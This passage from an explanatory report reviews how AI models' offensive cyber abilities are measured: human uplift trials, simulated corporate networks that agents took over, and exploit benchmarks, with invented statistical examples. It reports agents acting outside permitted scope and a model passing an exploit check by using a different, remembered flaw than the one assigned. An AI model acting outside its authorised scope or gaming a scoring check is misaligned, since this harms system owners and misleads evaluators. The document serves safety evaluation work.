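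The conditions were still easier than a real attack. The IT staff knew about the test and let through actions that they would normally have blocked. Professional engagements usually last one to two weeks, and that length might favour people, who were more likely than ARTEMIS to build on a first success. With only ten people and one scored run of each agent, the ranks could easily change in a repeat. The top professional had also studied the network from outside before the official start. The agents ran on models from 2025, and *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that newer models have since beaten the hardest simulated network that AISI had built. The second-place result is therefore a poor guide to how a current model would rank.

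## Experiments on how much AI helps people

A contest can show whether an agent beats a person, but not how much better that person would have done with the agent's help. Measuring this improvement, the uplift, takes an experiment with at least two groups. AISI describes the standard design, a randomised controlled trial. Researchers pick two comparable groups from the same population, give the model to only one of them, and attribute any later difference in results to the model. For a task that people either finish or don't,

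uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it.

If 20% of people finish a task without the model and 30% finish it with the model, the uplift is ten percentage points. This calculation doesn't use the model's own CTF score, and two models with the same score can produce different uplift if one of them gives unclear explanations.

The result also depends on what the control group may use. Attackers already have search engines, so a trial that kept the control group from using them would overstate how much the model adds. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a biology trial, therefore compared people who had language models with people who had internet access.

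Experiments need to assign AI access at random, because people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. Teams in the NeuroGrid contest chose for themselves whether to use AI agents. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that experienced teams with agents did much better than those without, while less skilled teams did worse with agents than without. The agents may have hindered the less skilled teams, or the beginners who chose to use agents may have known the least to begin with.

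### Why small trials often find nothing clear

Suppose, as an invented example, that researchers give 60 people a hacking challenge and let half of them use a model. Six of the 30 people without the model succeed, and nine of the 30 with it. The gain is ten points, but a few lucky or unlucky participants could have produced it. The usual 95% margin for a difference between two success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, with *n* people in each group, is

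1.96 × √[ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n* ].

If 20% of people succeed without the model and 30% succeed with it, with 30 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 22 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −12 to +32 points. This result is consistent with the model hindering people, having no effect, or more than doubling their success rate. Researchers would report "no statistically significant uplift", which many readers would take to mean that the model doesn't help.

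A larger trial with the same success rates would give a clearer answer:

| People in each group | 95% interval for a gain of 10 points |
|---|---|
| 30 | −12 to +32 |
| 120 | −1 to +21 |
| 300 | +3 to +17 |
| 1,000 | +6 to +14 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise in the success rate from 20% to 30%, researchers need about 290 people in each group, and few can find and supervise that many for a day of hacking.

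Very hard challenges cause a different problem. If nobody in either group succeeds, the measured uplift is zero, even though the model may have given people a small chance of success. In a group of 30 people using the model, all of them would fail about one time in twenty even if the true success rate were 9.5%. A trial of this size could fail to detect that a tool lets one novice in ten carry out a serious attack, which would worry governments. Researchers therefore often count partial progress as well, or measure how long each step takes.

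### Meta's trial of 2024

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Meta's Llama 3 405B helped 62 of the company's employees attack practice machines. Half of the volunteers had experience in offensive security. The other 31, whom the study calls novices, had technical backgrounds and could use a Linux terminal.

Each participant spent an hour attacking one machine with only a search engine, then an hour attacking another with the search engine and Llama. Both machines came from the easier levels of Hack The Box's practice site. Half the participants in each group started with one machine and half with the other, so that a difference in difficulty would not favour either condition. The researchers counted how many of four phases each person completed: finding out which services the machine ran, identifying a possible weakness, breaking in, and gaining full control.

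The 31 novices completed 32 phases without Llama and 39 with it, a rise of 22% but only seven phases. No novice completed all four phases in either hour. The experts completed 6% fewer phases with Llama. Neither change was statistically significant (*p* = 0.34 for novices and 0.75 for experts). A *p*-value of 0.34 means that a difference at least this large would appear about a third of the time even if the model had no effect.

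The trial had no separate control group. Everyone worked without Llama in the first hour and with it in the second. Participants may have done better in the second hour because they had just practised, or worse because they were tired or had a meeting to attend. A group that worked without Llama for both hours would have shown how much the order mattered.

Of the 31 novices, 22 said they had learned faster or more efficiently with Llama. But across the trial, participants' opinions of the model were almost unrelated to whether they had actually worked faster with it, so user surveys can't replace measuring its effect.

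Wan and colleagues concluded that any benefit to novices was "marginal and inconsistent". That conclusion is fair for a 2024 chatbot that could not interact with the target, so participants had to copy text between it and their terminal. It is weak evidence about today's agents, which run the commands themselves.

### RAND's trial with the chatbots of 2025

AISI commissioned a larger trial from RAND, an American research organisation, to measure how much AI helps attackers who are not experts. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the randomised trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The 157 participants were novices and technical users, including people with some background in cybersecurity. Only half of the participants could use AI.

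The AI group used leading chatbots of August 2025: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants had eight hours for challenges in three attack chains, each a series of questions leading up to a complete attack. The chains covered network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI seemed to help novices more:

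| | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in the share who completed the easiest chain | 18 points | 5 points |
| Speed of those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times faster with AI | 1.4 times faster with AI |

The estimates for completing whole chains were generally not statistically significant, and neither was the difference in speed. The small number of participants largely explains this. If there were as many novices as technical users and all of them tried the easiest chain, only about 39 novices had AI and 39 did not. The margin of error around an 18-point gain would then be about 20 points. RAND's result is therefore weak evidence that chatbots helped novices, and it gives even less support to the conclusion that they didn't.

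Another weakness of the speed comparison is that it includes only people who finished. If AI helped some slow participants finish who would otherwise have given up, their times would make the AI group look slower. The 2.2 figure could therefore understate the true saving.

AI helped novices most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue, rather than improving their work on every task. If they are right, chatbots of that generation were more likely to increase the number of people who attempt attacks than to make any one of them highly capable. RAND advises companies to prepare for more persistent attackers.

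Safeguards also affected the result. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer, and 40% of that half needed three or more follow-ups. Meta, by contrast, had given its volunteers an unmoderated version of Llama. RAND's figures measure what ordinary users could get from the products of 2025, and people with unrestricted models might have gained more.

### The same challenges with an agent

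RAND then gave the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The agent solved every challenge, each in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20 in fees. People with chatbots had almost never solved the harder challenges in eight hours. The researchers put no meaningful knowledge of hacking in their instructions to the agent, and stepped in only to deal with processes that had stopped responding.

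Both the models and how they were used had changed since the human trial, so the retest can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. Claude Code might have solved many of the challenges even with the models of August 2025, or the chatbots of April 2026 might have helped novices get much further than the earlier ones did.

The retest also had no new participants and no comparison group. It measured what an agent can do with very little supervision, so the claim about novices in its title is an inference, though a plausible one, since the instructions required no expertise. Still, RAND's researchers, unlike some novices, knew what a solved challenge looks like and could tell a stalled process from a slow one.

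Even so, the two studies together change what a trial needs to measure. With a chatbot, the user still has to carry out the attack, so uplift depends on how clear the model's instructions are and how well the user learns from them. If an agent carries out the whole attack, uplift depends mainly on how many people can get the agent to run. Suppose that 60 out of 100 novices manage to install an agent, that the agent always succeeds, and that no novice could succeed without it. The uplift is 60 percentage points. A more capable model wouldn't raise that figure, but a simpler installer or a lower price would. It would fall if the provider turned away suspicious customers.

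Sperisen and colleagues expect installation to become less of an obstacle, partly because chatbots can guide people through it. They consider it reasonable to assume that novices can already exploit many unpatched systems, or will be able to very soon. This assumption covers only unpatched systems, where repeating a known attack is much easier than finding a zero-day in a well-maintained system.

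One of the models also used the progress another model had made on the same target, which saved time and money. This is a flaw in the test, because the later run doesn't show what the model can do from a clean start. RAND also takes this as a warning that an agent may be able to reuse what an earlier intruder left behind on a system that its owner has only partly repaired.

RAND published its first report on May 28, 2026, and the retest on June 25. In between, readers of the first report could have concluded that AI gave would-be attackers little help, even though a commercially available agent could already do everything the trial had asked participants to do. The same thing has happened in biology. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reanalysed a 2025 laboratory trial and found that its models had often given wrong advice on points that 2026 models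 got right.

Trials with people take months to plan and run, so this problem will persist. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of such trials. The remedies they report include standard libraries of tasks and test systems with numbered versions. These let a team at least repeat the AI half of a trial quickly, as RAND did.

### People and agents working together

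Most people who use an agent can also intervene in its work, and two studies from 2026 looked at whether this helps. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) followed 41 players at a 24-hour university contest with 17 new challenges. All 41 had access to an assistant that ran on Claude models, so the study can't measure uplift, but it shows why people may get less out of a model than the model could achieve alone.

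Before the contest, 80% of the players expected to work with the assistant by trial and error, but the most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". Players with a lot of AI experience succeeded in 62% of the tasks they worked on with the assistant, compared with 27% for inexperienced players. Some of the weakest teams repeatedly asked for a complete solution in the same conversation, which worked only 13% of the time.

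Tang and colleagues also gave the challenges to agents working alone. The best, a commercial security agent running on one of the same Claude models, earned 4,900 of the 7,700 available points for about $95. That would have put it second among the human teams. Tang and colleagues blame poor prompting for much of the players' difficulty. But the agent also had the advantage of up to three attempts at each challenge and of running its own commands, while players often ran them by hand and pasted back the output.

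A contest challenge is small enough for a person to hand over entirely to an AI. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested people on something closer to a company's network, with a publicly accessible outer zone and internal networks behind it. The researchers matched 40 participants into 20 pairs, mainly by penetration-testing experience, and randomly chose one member of each pair to use AI. That person worked with Claude Code running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model, while the other could not use any language model. Everyone had eight hours. Experts then checked each reported weakness and scored its severity from one to eight points.

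| | 20 people with AI | 20 people without AI | The same agent alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Average number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Found a weakness on an internal network | 13 people | 3 people | No |
| Acted outside the permitted scope | 15 people | 2 people | Yes |

This trial was smaller than RAND's, but the effect was large enough to show clearly. The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. If AI made no difference, that many wins would occur about once in 5,000 trials. With AI, 65% of people found a weakness on an internal network, compared with 15% without it, a difference of 50 points. The formula from the invented example, which ignores the pairing, gives an interval of roughly 24 to 76 points for that difference. There is therefore little doubt that AI helped, though how much it helped is uncertain.

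AI helped some people more than others, and skill still mattered. The highest score, 158, went to someone working without AI, while the best score with AI was 135. People without AI also found 16 weaknesses that nobody in the AI group reported, including one of the most severe kind.

A single score can be a misleading measure of uplift. Of the 20 people who used the agent, 13 got beyond the outer zone, which the agent never did alone. Comparing scores would suggest that the users added nothing, because the agent scored higher alone than the average person who used it. Yu and colleagues conclude that people and AI together can get further than either can alone. That may be true, but the agent had only one run. Even if it had the same 65% chance of getting beyond the outer zone as the people who used it, a single run would fail about one time in three.

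The recordings are better evidence that people contributed something. The 20 participants with AI intervened 1,131 times, or about once every eight or nine minutes each. In nearly half of the interventions they told the agent what to do next, and the largest share came after an initial break-in, when the agent was trying to get further. All 40 participants had got into the outer zone, so few can have been complete beginners. On a network of this size, running an agent well may still take some of the knowledge that people no longer needed for RAND's short challenges, though a stronger model might need less steering.

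Yu and colleagues chose their model partly because it rarely refuses authorised security work. Their result is therefore closer than RAND's to how much a model without strict safeguards could help someone. It also shows a risk for legitimate testers, because people with AI took 505 actions against machines or networks that they had no permission to target, compared with eight by people without it. Four participants took 87% of the 505, but most of the others with AI took at least one.

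### Passive targets and missing defenders

None of these experiments had defenders who fought back. Sperisen and colleagues describe RAND's targets as passive, vulnerable systems, and doubt that evaluators can learn much more from such targets now that agents solve them so easily. They call for tests with defenders who can detect and counter attacks.

Tests of this kind are harder to build and cost much more. Their results also depend on the defenders' skill, so a model might look dangerous against one team and harmless against another. To compare two models, evaluators would need the same or equally skilled defenders, who could not use anything they had learned from facing the first model. RAND still considers the extra realism necessary, and in June it expected that simulated networks of passive systems would soon become too easy as well. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz,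 2026) reports that AISI's hardest network, which newer models have since beaten, was hardened and had no planted route for an attacker.

RAND's studies also leave out how much AI helps defenders. An experiment could measure how much AI helps each side by giving it to attackers only, defenders only, both or neither. The figures below are invented.

| Share of attacks that succeed | Defenders without AI | Defenders with AI |
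|---|---|---|
| Attackers without AI | 20% | 8% |
| Attackers with AI | 40% | 18% |

A trial that looks only at attackers measures just the left-hand column, an uplift of 20 points. Once both sides have AI, attacks succeed slightly less often than before anyone had it. But if attackers get AI a year before defenders, twice as many attacks succeed during that year.

There is much less evidence on how much AI helps defenders. In the *AI cybersecurity study* by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, 45 analysts at a security company asked ChatGPT-4 more than 3,000 questions, mostly for routine jobs such as interpreting technical data and editing text. The number of questions shows that defenders find the model useful, but not how much it improves their work. To measure that, researchers would have to compare how many attacks similar analysts catch with and without the model.

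## Tests on simulated networks

Most of the trials with people used small targets, each built with a deliberate way in. A company's network is harder to attack because it has many machines, most of them useless to an intruder, who may need a dozen steps to reach the valuable ones. Evaluators imitate such networks with a cyber range, a simulated network on which a model can attempt an attack from start to finish.

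### What a network adds to a single challenge

Suppose the town library's website runs on a server in the council's network. A CTF challenge would end when the solver reads the librarians' noticeboard. On a cyber range, that could be the first of thirty steps. The solver would then have to find the other machines on the network, work out which might lead to the payroll system, give up on the ones that don't, and remember details that become useful only hours later.

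Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that a CTF challenge could include all of this, but few do. Most challenges consist of a few containers, nearly always running Linux and all visible to one another. The challenges have few false trails and little of the dull exploration that real intrusions require, because it would not attract contestants. Ghanem, who worked on AISI's ranges, suspects that the dull parts contain many of the bottlenecks where evaluators most need to compare models with people.

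AISI builds its ranges from virtual machines, which are complete simulated computers running on its own servers. This lets it mix operating systems, put firewalls between parts of the network and install the monitoring tools a company would use. People do much of the design by hand, because software that assembles ranges automatically struggles to create coherent details, such as a document on one machine that holds a clue about another part of the network. Ghanem found that most existing ranges were unsuitable because they were built to train people or to test much older AI systems. The engineers who could build better ones are mostly busy defending real networks.

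Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, on which GPT-5.3-Codex solved nothing, distinguishes three levels of test. A task measures one skill. A path combines several steps along one branch of an attack, so the model also has to plan. A campaign simulates the full attack, with obstacles and several possible routes. CTF challenges are mostly tasks, though some of the harder ones are short paths.

### The arithmetic of a long chain

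Suppose an attack has *n* independent steps, and the attacker gets one try at each, with probability *p* of success. The chance of completing the attack is then *p*<sup>n</sup>. The table uses *n* = 32 because AISI's best-known range has 32 steps. Its last column allows a second try at any step that fails.

| Chance of success per step | All 32 steps, no retries | All 32 steps, one retry at each |
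|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 72% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% |
| 99% | 72% | 99.7% |

An agent that succeeds at 95% of single steps would look nearly perfect on a set of CTF challenges, but without retries it would complete the chain less than one time in five. Raising its per-step success rate to 99% would make it nearly four times as likely to finish. That improvement would barely show in scores on a saturated CTF set but would be much larger in results on a range.

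The last column shows how much success depends on recovering from failed steps. An agent that succeeds at 90% of steps but notices its failures and tries again does as well as one that succeeds at 99% and never retries. Noticing failures is also a skill, because a command can fail silently or appear to work.

The formula explains why a model can be excellent at isolated skills and still fail at whole attacks, but it doesn't predict a score, because real steps are neither independent nor equally hard. Something the agent learns early may make several later steps easy, or a mistaken belief about the network may cause them to fail.

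### Seven models on two ranges

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports AISI's comparison of seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two cyber ranges. The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first exploration to full takeover. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system in seven steps.

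GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps on the corporate range with a budget of 10 million tokens. Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, averaged 9.8 with the same budget. Progress on the industrial range was much slower. The newest models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run got beyond the third step.

Models also completed more steps when given more computing. The number of steps rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each tenfold increase added a similar number. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the researchers saw no sign of a plateau. An operator can get this gain by spending more money, without any expertise.

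With logarithmic growth, however, each additional step takes more tokens than the last. In a later comparison by AISI with up to 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, about six more than with a tenth of the budget. If every further tenfold increase also added six, an average of 32 steps would require several hundred times as many tokens. This is a crude extrapolation, but it suggests that in early 2026 an attacker planning a long attack would have gained more by waiting for the next model than by spending more on the current one.

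Step counts also overstate how far a model got. The study's best run completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. Those steps would take a human expert about six of the estimated 14 hours for the whole range, or 43%. The remaining ten steps would take the expert about 48 minutes each on average, compared with about 16 minutes for the completed ones. These times are rough, as AISI has also put the whole range at 20 hours.

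### The first completed takeover

In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens, and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The seven unfinished attempts must therefore have averaged about 18 steps. The model was still making progress when it reached the token limit, so AISI expected a higher limit to raise the score.

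Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts on AISI's expert-level CTF tasks, but only 30% on the range. The tests differ in difficulty, but a lower rate on the range is to be expected because the chance of completing a chain of steps falls as the chain gets longer.

AISI concluded only that the model can attack at least small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone has given it access to the network. The simulated network had a planted attack route, no defensive tools and nobody monitoring it.

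Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower. That failure is weak evidence about whether it can attack industrial equipment, because the model got stuck in the ordinary IT systems that came first. A month later, AISI tested a newer version of the model, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

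The rise from three completions to six is weak evidence of improvement. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear more than a third of the time. The result on Cooling Tower is more informative, because the February models had never got past the third step.

A model that completes a 32-step chain three times in ten may be only slightly less reliable at each step than one that completes it six times in ten. If all the steps were equally hard, the first model would need an effective success rate of 96.3% per step, including retries, and the second 98.4%. Small gains in reliability can therefore cause sudden jumps in completion rate, which makes it hard to forecast how long a range will remain a useful test.

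### Zero Energy

After April, AISI built a series of harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and its network has separately managed corporate, administrative and research parts. The security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design.

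AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that Zero Energy differs from The Last Ones in having stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route to compromise. Zorz reports that the controls include encrypted or signed internal traffic, software that monitors each machine for malicious activity, and a dedicated workstation for the most powerful administrator accounts.

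Leaving out the planted route partly answers the objection that a CTF solver knows a solution exists. But if every model had failed, AISI could not easily have told whether the models lacked the skill or the network had no exploitable flaw.

Each model started without login credentials on a machine connected to the network. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the research systems, and it received no other guidance.

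| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, but it could still fail sometimes, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would get the same result about one time in twenty. Even a 78% success rate would be remarkable on a range this difficult.

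GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, failed to complete Zero Energy, which shows that the range was not trivially easy. AISI notes that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. The two Astra models saturated the range the first time AISI used it, so they differed only in time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra was almost three times as fast as the other Astra model and cost about 60% less.

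GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73 million tokens, less than the 100 million that AISI had allowed on the easier range in April, so a bigger token budget doesn't explain the result.

Press coverage concentrated on the fastest run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that this run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The typical run took three times as long. Some reports also contrasted those five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares passing a test with building one. It doesn't show how the models compare with human attackers.

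How the models worked may matter more than the times. AISI reported that they formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned on different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. A model can usually follow a planted route by recognising a familiar weakness, so those ranges may have given models less reason to work this way. But GPT-5.6 Sol made no progress on the same network, which suggests that the behaviour reflects a new ability in the newer models as well as the change of network.

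### How much the caveats matter

AISI and the press reports list many ways Zero Energy differed from a real company. Some made the attack easier and others made it harder.

| Condition | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| No person or AI system responded to alarms | Easier |
| AISI had turned off some built-in Windows protections | Easier |
| The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onward | Easier |
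| A misconfiguration gave the models better access than intended | Easier |
| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | Either way, as it offered fewer ways in but less to search |
| The models had no internet access | Harder |
| Nobody guided the models, and a better harness might have helped them | Harder |

The Windows protections are missing partly because AISI uses virtual machines inside other virtual machines, where the protections don't run well. A real company wouldn't have this problem, though not every company turns the protections on.

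The misconfiguration is more serious. AISI meant the models to start outside the network and first compromise its outward-facing systems, but an error in the set-up let them reach protected internal systems from the beginning. They still had no credentials, but AISI says they were effectively in the position of an intruder who already has a foothold. The Zero Energy results therefore show what the models can do once inside a hardened network, but are much weaker evidence of whether they could get in. AISI plans to test the two stages separately in the next version.

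AISI also tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do with the public version.

AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models as Critical, in particular the criterion about carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal. The strength of that support depends on what counts as hardened. Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on other targets and found that it could consistently exploit high-impact vulnerabilities, but according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model did not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". AISI's and Irregular's findings are compatible if Irregular's hardest targets were better protected than Zero Energy, or if the model had less time to attack them.

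A cautious reading is that both models can reliably take over a small, well-designed network from an initial foothold when nobody responds. That is a big advance on April, when the best model completed a network with a planted route three times in ten. AISI can't say how big, because it can't quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than April's network. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had expected the range to last "a lot longer".

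### The official response

The NCSC responded on the day AISI published. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), by Peter Haigh, addresses every organisation, not only those with valuable secrets. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and asked organisations to reassess their risk. It advised IT teams to expose less to the internet and install security updates within hours.

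The Zero Energy result indirectly supports the advice about internet exposure, even though the models skipped the outward-facing systems. If an intruder who gets inside is likely to succeed even on a well-designed network, keeping intruders out matters more than it used to.

Faster updates would help against attacks that use known flaws. They would help less against a model that finds its own way through a system, as AISI says the Astra models do, although an up-to-date network would have given those models fewer flaws to exploit. Neither measure deals with an intruder who is already inside, and Zero Energy does not show how well a security team would do against one.

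### Adding defenders who respond

In April, AISI said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, and RAND's researchers have since called for similar tests. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines but no security team. Ghanem had said in 2025 that the ability to avoid detection was probably the first thing to check when evaluating these risks.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51% on Irregular's short evasion challenges, one point below GPT-6 Astra. It trailed Astra by six points in network attacks and by 15 in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

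AISI also tested both of these models, and on Zero Energy one always failed while the other always succeeded. A better ability to hide probably does not explain that difference. The gap might have been smaller on a range that penalized detection.

Defenders who respond to attacks would change the results. In a simple example, three agents attempt a 32-step range and repeat each step until it works. On every try, successful or not, there is a 5% chance that defenders notice it and end the attack.

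| Invented example: success per try | Average tries needed for 32 steps | Completes the attack, no responders | Completes the attack, with responders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 32 | 100% | 19% |
| 70% | 46 | 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 64 | 100% | 4% |

Without responders, all three agents get a perfect score. With them, the least precise agent completes the attack about a fifth as often as the most precise one. Retries help an unreliable agent succeed on an undefended range, but when defenders respond, they add to its risk of being caught. The example overstates how well defenders would do, because it assumes that they respond immediately. If a company doesn't check its alarms until Monday morning, an agent that starts on Friday evening and needs 15 hours would finish before anyone looked.

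Evaluators can study detection before they build a fully defended range. Ghanem suggests installing realistic monitoring tools and recording whether an agent triggers an alert, even if nobody responds to it. Defenders could also use these records to learn what an AI agent's activity looks like and recognise it on their own networks.

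## Tests on real software

Evaluators build cyber ranges for testing, so a range is only as realistic as its designers can make it. Other tests use accidental flaws in products that people rely on every day, such as browsers, databases and phones. Most of these tests involve a single program, so they show less than a range does about whether a model can carry out a whole attack, but more about whether it can defeat software that skilled engineers have tried to secure.

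### Reproducing, exploiting and discovering flaws

A model can be good at one kind of work on real vulnerabilities and poor at another. Testing each kind removes a different doubt about CTF results.

| Task | What the model gets | Doubt it removes | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a known vulnerability | A description of the flaw and the program's code | Whether the skill extends from small puzzles to large programs | Whether the model could do harm with the flaw |
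| Turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit | The flaw, often with the official fix | Whether the model can get past the protections in real software | Whether it could have found the flaw itself, or remembers a published attack |
| Find a new vulnerability | The software and a goal | Whether the model needs a planted flaw, a hint or a published solution | Whether it would succeed against defenders who respond |

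Reproducing a vulnerability means writing an input that triggers it, often crashing the program. *CyberGym* tests models on this task with 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. A good result shows that a model can navigate code that nobody simplified for a contest. But crashing a program falls far short of breaking into a system, and ordinary automated testing tools also cause crashes.

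*ExploitGym* tests the step after CyberGym, in which the agent receives an input that triggers a flaw and must write a working exploit. Flaws that already have a fix still matter because attackers can study the fix to find the flaw, and many users install updates late.

In practice the tasks overlap. Work on CyberGym's known flaws also uncovered 34 zero-days. Defenders need all three skills and must also repair the flaws they find. *BountyBench* (2025) tests detection, exploitation and repair separately on 25 real systems, and found that two of its five agents, Codex CLI and Claude Code, were better at defence than at attack.

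### CVE-Bench and web applications

CVE-Bench was one of the three tests behind OpenAI's decision to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) collects 40 critical vulnerabilities in free web applications, all published within about six weeks in 2024. Setting up each application and reproducing the attack took 5 to 24 hours. An agent succeeds if it achieves any of eight outcomes, such as reading a protected file, logging in as the administrator or making the site stop responding. The best agents of the time succeeded on 13% of the vulnerabilities when given five attempts and a description of the flaw.

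About a year later, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%, on single attempts and without a description of the flaw. OpenAI also withheld the source code, so the models had to probe each application from outside. The improvement since 2025 is very large.

The 90% is still weaker evidence than it looks. The flaws had been public since 2024, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of them. OpenAI also used version 1.0 of the benchmark. According to *CyberEvolver* (2026), a later audit found problems with the validity of its scoring, which version 2.0 addressed. Some of the successes OpenAI counted might not have counted under version 2.0.

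The benchmark also covers only web applications, and OpenAI's experts considered the flaws in them fairly straightforward. OpenAI retired it in September 2026 along with its CTF set.

### Where models get stuck

A pass-or-fail test can't show how close a failed attempt came. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides exploitation into 16 steps in five stages. Its 41 vulnerabilities all date from 2024 or later and are in V8, the engine that runs websites' code in Google's Chrome browser. V8 is a hard target, and Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each flaw in this set. The agent gets the official fix and a description of the flaw. A program checks each step and changes its secret values between rounds, so an exploit with copied values fails.

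The results from May 2026 show how far three models got in up to three runs of 300 turns each.

| Stage | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Set off the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Gained limited control inside the engine | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Extended that control beyond the engine's protective boundary | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Ran code of its own choosing | 18 | 0 | 0 |

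The first row takes little skill, since the fix shows where the flaw is. Each of the other rows, reported alone, would lead to a quite different conclusion. Mythos Preview looks moderately better than GPT-5.5 at setting off flaws, but it completed 18 exploits and GPT-5.5 completed none. (GPT-5.5 did complete one when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's own harness.) A test that stops at a crash would have missed most of the difference between the two models.

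The harness also changed which of two models scored higher. When Lee and Brumley's software reminded models to submit their work or keep going, GPT-5.5 reached the middle stage on 22 vulnerabilities instead of 13. The same reminders cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's total from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended early with technical errors.

Experts can also misjudge what a model can do. Mythos Preview once carried out an approach that Lee and another specialist had privately rejected as too complex to work reliably. But the benchmark requires only an exploit that works on one fixed version of V8. Lee and Brumley point out that an attacker would still have to make the exploit work on other versions, get it past security software and do something useful with it.

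### A perfect score and a fresh set

Four months later, OpenAI reported a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model normally earns a sixteenth of the marks for each step it achieves in any of five attempts, but it gets full marks for a vulnerability if any attempt runs code of its choosing. Astra therefore ran code of its choosing in all 41 challenges, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tested.

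Astra did not exploit all 41 vulnerabilities. In one challenge, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different published flaw in the same software, and used that instead. It received full marks because the scoring program checks whether the code ran, regardless of which flaw allowed it to. OpenAI acknowledged that exposure to old vulnerabilities may have inflated the result.

ExploitGym guards against such substitutions by using an AI judge to check that the agent used the intended flaw. Lee and Brumley had avoided AI judges because their verdicts can vary between runs. Astra's success rate on ExploitGym was 42.4%, compared with 30.3% for Sol, so Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench doesn't show that it has mastered exploitation in general.

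To reduce the effect of memorization, OpenAI assembled a new set of 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities that maintainers had disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for Sol.

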